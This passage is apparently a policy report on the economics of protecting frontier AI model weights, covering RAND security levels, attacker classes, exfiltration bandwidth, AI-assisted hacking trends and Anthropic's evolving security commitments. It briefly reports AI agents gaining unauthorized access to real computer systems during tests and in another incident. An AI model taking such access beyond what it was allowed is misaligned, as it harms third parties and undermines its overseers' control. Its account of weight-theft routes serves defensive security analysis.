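Construction delays are expensive too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay from any cause would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. If the cost rises in proportion to time and size, a one-month delay to a one-gigawatt site would cost over $400 million. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later, and some can't be added later at all. A lab that waits to add security until its models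 are dangerous may therefore face the longest delay when a delay would hurt it most.

Competition makes the problem worse. In a hypothetical example, two labs each choose between ordinary and strong security. Strong security costs a lab $100 million and prevents $150 million of its own expected losses. But if only one lab adopts it, that lab's research falls behind and it loses $200 million of profit to the other.

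| | Lab B: ordinary security | Lab B: strong security |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A: ordinary security** | A: $0, B: $0 | A: +$200 million, B: −$150 million |
| **Lab A: strong security** | A: −$150 million, B: +$200 million | A: +$50 million, B: +$50 million |

Each lab earns more with ordinary security, whatever the other does, so both choose it, although each would be $50 million better off if both chose strong security. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom. A rule that applied to both labs would solve it, but an American rule wouldn't slow a competitor in China.

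### What rewards a careful developer

A lab that is far ahead has more to lose from a theft, so it has good reason to spend more on security. If the developer in the example stood to lose $20 billion instead of $5 billion, its optimal spending would rise from $124 million to $347 million and the remaining risk would fall to 2.2%. A lab whose models are barely better than free ones has much less reason to protect them.

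Business customers also care about security. A bank, for example, doesn't want the confidential documents it sends to a lab stolen. But a lab could protect customers' documents well and its own weights badly, and customers can't easily check how well it protects either. They tend to rely on certificates, which may cover the wrong dangers. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls the sites that train frontier models a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value and attract both capable states and sophisticated insiders. Existing standards were not designed for such sites.

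Reputation is a weaker incentive than it looks. A theft may stay secret, and Mercor's revenue kept growing after its breach.

Government contracts could do more, because an agency can demand a particular level of protection and send its own inspectors. In the worked example, the developer would lose $330 million by spending the amount that is best for everyone. A contract that required this spending and brought in more than $330 million of profit would make it worthwhile for the developer. Thiergart proposes rewards that work in the same way, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a certain level of security.

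### RAND's attackers and security levels

The Gordon–Loeb model treats security as a single quantity that a company buys by the dollar. RAND (2024) instead asked what it would take to stop particular kinds of attackers from stealing weights. It interviewed more than 30 experts and identified 38 attack vectors, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used most of them.

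RAND then defined five classes of attackers and, for each class, a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should usually stop it. The resources in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks | $10,000 |
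| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals for several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 specialists for a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists for years | $1 billion |

SL3 covers both insiders and gangs because stopping either takes about the same investment, even though insiders have less money and skill. The most capable states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, so a leading lab can't assume it is too minor to be a target.

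SL2 mostly requires a company to apply good industry practice everywhere. At SL3, staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. SL4 relies on hardware, for example to limit how fast data can leave the system. At SL5, weights that aren't serving customers sit on a completely isolated network.

SL3 requires two independent layers of defense, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If an attacker had a one-in-three chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through 11% of attacks, four would let through 1.2% and eight 0.015%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. One bribed administrator who controls several of them could make the real figure much higher.

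The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states if they made the theft a priority. They also disagreed about whether a lab had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. A developer that wants to save money can therefore find a respectable expert who thinks the most expensive measures are unnecessary.

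### Where the labs stand and what SL5 would cost

Labs don't publish their security levels. Thiergart personally estimated in May 2025 that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. That estimate is now a year and a half old. A separate report, described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, found that neither labs nor data centers could prevent a state from stealing weights. IAPS also thought AI data centers were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

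These assessments fit the economic argument fairly well. Criminals and dishonest employees, whom SL3 should stop, can cost a developer money directly. Much of the damage from theft by a foreign intelligence service would fall on other people, and preventing it costs far more. But the labs might have settled on the same level of security for technical reasons, since RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024.

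RAND has since become more optimistic about protecting finished models while they run. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers or governments could now use proven technology to build SL5 sites for running them. Such a site would have limited connections to the outside world, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends these sites for national security and emergency response, not for an ordinary chatbot service. They would not protect a model during training.

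Nevo put the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars and expected the government to own them. That is far above anything in the worked example. If the facilities cost $30 billion and eliminated a 10% risk of theft, they would pay for themselves only if a theft did more than $300 billion of damage.

But this comparison overstates the cost of security, because much of the money would presumably buy chips, buildings and power that a lab needs anyway. If security added only 10%, or $3 billion, to the cost of a $30 billion site, it would be worth having once a theft could do more than $30 billion of damage. The extra cost matters more than the total, but public estimates don't separate the two.

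### Attackers who change their plans

Gordon and Loeb say their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. It also doesn't account for harm to outsiders or for attackers who respond to a company's defenses. A frontier lab is therefore well outside the model's intended use, and the most serious problem is the omission of attackers' responses.

An attacker who meets a strong defense can look for a weaker one. Suppose that hacking a lab has a 10% chance of success and recruiting an employee has an 8% chance. The lab spends $100 million to cut the chance of a successful hack to 5%. If the attacker then recruits an employee instead, the lab's risk falls only from 10% to 8%. RAND makes the same point about its 38 attack vectors, noting that extra protection against hacking doesn't make up for a gap in physical security.

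Some attackers give up when the cost rises. A criminal who expects to make $20 million from a theft won't spend $25 million on it. The lab then gains more than the Gordon–Loeb model predicts, because the attack never happens. But if the criminal robs a less careful competitor instead, the public gains much less than the lab.

Adding $5 million to the cost of an attack will hardly deter a state that expects to gain $2 billion. The added cost may also be smaller than it looks from outside. RAND warns against judging an attack by what its tools would cost to develop, because a state already has many of them and can reuse them. The first $100 million of security might therefore halve the risk from criminals but barely reduce the risk from an intelligence service. That risk might not fall much until the lab has enough layers of security to stop such an attacker. If those layers cost $600 million,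 a lab that spends $400 million may get very little protection from a state.

### Attacks are getting cheaper

RAND defined its classes of attackers when an operation's strength depended mainly on how many skilled people it could employ. AI models can now do some of those people's work. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of a set of expert-level hacking tasks that no model could do before April 2025.

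The same model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is only weak evidence that the model could break into a well-guarded lab.

But someone who can run such a model needs to hire fewer experts. RAND's scale is based on the assumption that attackers with little money also have little skill, but an attacker's budget may soon be a poor way to tell amateurs from professionals. A developer's safeguards can keep its customers from using a model this way, but they don't restrict anyone who downloads an open-weight model of similar ability, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

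Other tests show rapid improvement. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its earlier estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, the length grows 5.9 times in a year, rather than 2.8 times.

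Models still fail at the hardest work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the OpenAI model solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. A top state's specialists can probably still do things that these models can't.

In the worked example, cheaper attacks would raise the initial risk. If that risk doubled from 10% to 20%, the developer's best spending would rise by about 75%, from $124 million to $216 million, but the remaining risk would still rise from 4.5% to 6.3%.

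AI can also help defenders, for example by finding flaws before attackers do. If it also doubled the effectiveness of each security dollar, the developer could bring the risk back to 4.5% by spending $174 million. But Nevo expects attackers to benefit first, because they can try a new tool immediately, while a company has to test and approve it before using it on important systems.

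## Anthropic's security commitments from 2023 to 2026

In theory, a developer buys less security than the public needs, but this is hard to check because labs don't publish their security levels. But Anthropic has published its security commitments since 2023 and dated every revision, so it is possible to trace what happened to them as they became more expensive to keep.

### The first promises

On September 19, 2023, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own precautions. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe would require ASL-3 precautions, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready.

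At ASL-3, criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and states could not do so "without significant expense." Anthropic worked out the measures with the team behind RAND's then-unpublished study of weight security.

The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, covered fewer attackers. It listed those the ASL-3 security standard should stop, including criminal gangs, corporate spies, most employees and states that attack many targets at once. It left out states that specifically target Anthropic, while the 2023 version had promised at least to make theft expensive for them.

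According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company also dropped a promise to protect its ASL-2 models against distillation because those models had not reached potentially harmful capabilities. This reasoning made sense for a policy about catastrophes but ignored commercial copying. US agencies date the first Chinese distillation campaigns to late 2024. By October 2026, Anthropic had new defenses, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that they cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%.

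### Insiders and the activation of ASL-3

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic again narrowed the list of attackers covered by ASL-3. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." It now excluded all "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders," so it no longer promised to stop a skilled employee who stole for personal reasons, or any employee working for a government.

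Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level was many people using a model without effective safeguards to make weapons. A universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards for anyone who copies it, was more likely than theft to cause that, and few employees could steal the weights anyway.

The argument is reasonable for weapons made by amateurs but weaker for espionage, because a foreign government needs only one copy of the weights, and recruiting an employee may be its cheapest way to get one.

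Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. It had just made that standard easier to meet. Since October 2024, its policy had required ASL-3 unless Anthropic could show that a model was sufficiently far from the danger thresholds. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, though it had not established that it was.

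### How the controls protect the weights

Anthropic described many of the controls in a non-binding plan in October 2024. It has not published how much of its researchers' time the controls take, so the figures below are based on assumptions.

The control most specific to weights is a limit on outgoing data, which Anthropic introduced with ASL-3 in 2025. A thief who can send 10 megabytes a second out of a data center without setting off an alarm would need more than three days to copy a 2.8-terabyte model, the size estimated earlier for Kimi K3. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take 32 days. The thief could halve that to 16 days by rounding each weight to half as many bits, but defenders would still have more than two weeks to notice.

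Customers' answers are small enough to get through, since 10 megabytes holds about 2.5 million tokens of text. Researchers are more likely to run into the limit, because copying 500 gigabytes of experimental records to another site would take 14 hours at the higher rate and almost six days at the lower one. The limit mainly deters outside hackers and insiders who want the whole file, and does almost nothing to protect know-how. If each of the 1,255 documents Linwei Ding copied from Google were a megabyte, transferring them all would take 21 minutes even at the lower rate.

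The second control in the plan is that nobody would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. Anthropic wrote that an engineer would need a justification, a colleague's approval and a hardware authentication device to get temporary access. If 300 engineers each make two requests a week, and each request takes ten minutes of the engineer's time and five of the approver's, the lab loses 150 hours a week, or about four full-time people. That is a small amount of staff time for stopping a lone insider or a hacker who has stolen one person's login. The control won't stop two employees who work together, and it won't help if the approver accepts requests without reading them.

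Anthropic planned tools that would let researchers run experiments on a model without direct access to its weights, which most of them don't need. Restricting access this way mainly deters theft by ordinary employees, such as an engineer who copies files before leaving for a rival. How much it slows research depends on how good the tools are, because a researcher with an unusual idea may have to wait for someone to build a new one.

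Anthropic also planned to let employees' computers run only approved software, and to buy them directly from vetted manufacturers. These controls are meant to stop criminals and spies who plant malicious programs or tamper with equipment. They may take more time than the approvals do, since AI researchers often try new software. Someone who loses a full day to an approval five times a year loses about 2% of the working year.

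Other measures take almost none of the researchers' time. Anthropic planned to plant fake weights to expose anyone who opened them, and to sweep its offices for surveillance equipment, such as the recorder allegedly hidden at OpenAI.

### A policy that depends on rivals

Until 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025 text) allowed the company to store or deploy a model that had crossed a danger threshold only once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. If the company couldn't put them in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk by other means until it could.

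On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, which now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8 and keeps this division.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
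|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Prevent opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research and log all critical development work | Roughly RAND's SL4 |

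Anthropic therefore thinks the two more dangerous kinds of model need protection against leading state agencies, but it doesn't promise to provide that protection on its own. It describes its plans for improving security as "not hard commitments but rather public goals."

Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research.

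Anthropic's earlier promises had exceptions, although the company describes them as having applied whatever its rivals did. The 2023 policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, and the 2024 policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In 2026, the exception about competitors became the general rule for the most expensive measures.

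Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it must then match their precautions.

Neither situation is likely to arise soon. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also struggle to get strong evidence about the security of all its competitors. If it learns that one rival has adopted a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match that safeguard, but not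 necessarily a delay.

Some of the 2026 changes strengthened security. Anthropic had been sharing complete reports on its models' risks with all regular-clearance staff. In July, it reduced the requirement to sharing them with at least 200 employees, partly because the reports could contain highly sensitive information. The change makes leaks less likely, but it also means fewer people can notice if the company is taking too much risk.

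### The six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (how reliably the model behaves as intended). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision.

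Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the pretraining delay.

As part of its security work, Anthropic is replacing other companies' software with its own code, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). The attack on Mercor through the free LiteLLM library shows why a lab might want to do that. But it is expensive, because Anthropic's engineers will have to write and maintain programs that the company could have got cheaply or for free.

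The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and a run that starts in January can use what the researchers learn in the meantime.

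Amodei also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The group expected more from this commitment. If it stayed in force while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later than otherwise.

The commercial cost of the pretraining delay could be much larger than the forecast of two or three days suggests. In an earlier example, a month of lead time was worth $500 million, so six weeks would cost $690 million. Anthropic expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. If it makes up a third, the cost falls to $460 million. If the delay set the company back by only two and a half days, the cost would be about $41 million. But the forecast is about when dangerous abilities will arrive, not when Anthropic will have a better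 model to sell, so the higher figures are probably closer to what the company gave up.

Anthropic could afford any of these sums. It had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. It had already told investors in its prospectus that safeguards against model theft had delayed frontier training by more than a month, EconoTimes reported, though this may be the same delay. Investors didn't seem worried by Amodei's announcement. The shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). One morning's price is weak evidence of their view, especially since Amodei also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals.

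The decision suggests that a rich developer near the front will give up some weeks of lead time for security and alignment together, even when its own policy doesn't require it. It is unclear how much lead time it would give up for security alone, or how much of this delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time for post-training anyway, which outsiders can't check.

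### Promises at other labs and duties in law

OpenAI revised its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The company promised stronger safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development for a model rated "Critical." It also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

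Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was more specific about attackers. In the February 2025 version, the company recommended RAND security levels for different model abilities, from SL2 for several kinds of misuse up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. But it said its own use of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them. All three leading labs therefore had exceptions for competition, and Anthropic was not the first to put one at the center of its policy.

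xAI published less. In its August 2025 framework, it claimed enough security to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. It gave few details, and it didn't promise stronger protection as its models became more dangerous.

US law adds little to these promises. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every six and a half minutes at its October run rate. A developer has to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a document separate from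 its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California wouldn't necessarily enforce the policy's wording.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The requirement has applied since August 2025, and regulators have been able to impose fines since August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger. For a company with sales of $81 billion, 3% would be $2.4 billion. That is enough to affect a security budget, but it is debatable whether "adequate" cybersecurity must be able to stop a foreign intelligence service.

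### Did competition bend the promises?

Critics expect companies to break voluntary promises when keeping them would mean falling behind competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate and that by trying to lead, it pushes other labs to go faster. Häggström (2026) dismissed the 14-day wait as far too short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

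The timing of the revisions gives the critics some support, because Anthropic weakened each promise as the time to keep it approached. It excluded more insiders eight days before it had to meet the standard. In February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, it replaced the old policy, which would have required security beyond ASL-3 for still more capable models. The dates don't prove why Anthropic made these changes, and it gave other reasons for both.

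The companies argue that no lab can withstand the losses from slowing down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down unilaterally and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

Amodei accepts that this pressure exists but thinks competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described asking new recruits who had turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He wrote that the companies then became much more interested in the same practices.

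Some evidence supports his view. Hours after his announcement, OpenAI's leaders wrote that their company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, Deutscher reported. OpenAI may have had its own reasons, since its agents had broken into another company's systems that July. Still, a six-week delay hurts Anthropic much less if its closest competitor is waiting too.

Anthropic has kept ASL-3 in place since May 2025 while its sales grew enormously, and controls such as second-person approval cost a large lab very little. The claim that one firm can't bear the burden is therefore too broad, though it is more convincing for SL4 and SL5, which could take far longer than six weeks to build and would slow research afterward. In the published record, Anthropic has kept the protections it already had and made its most demanding future ones depend on what its rivals do.

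Published promises are also only a rough guide to how well a lab protects itself. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted "a failure of operational security" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. One cause was a misconfigured test environment run by a supplier. Nobody stole weights, but Anthropic's written policy had not prevented the supplier's basic mistake.

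Amodei has proposed that government or licensed auditors use simulated cyberattacks to test how well labs protect their weights. The results would be much better evidence than a policy document, but auditors would also need the power to act on a bad result. A related plan would require labs to convince auditors that a model is safe. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) warned that pressure to keep going could turn that process into a stamp of approval for dangerous work.
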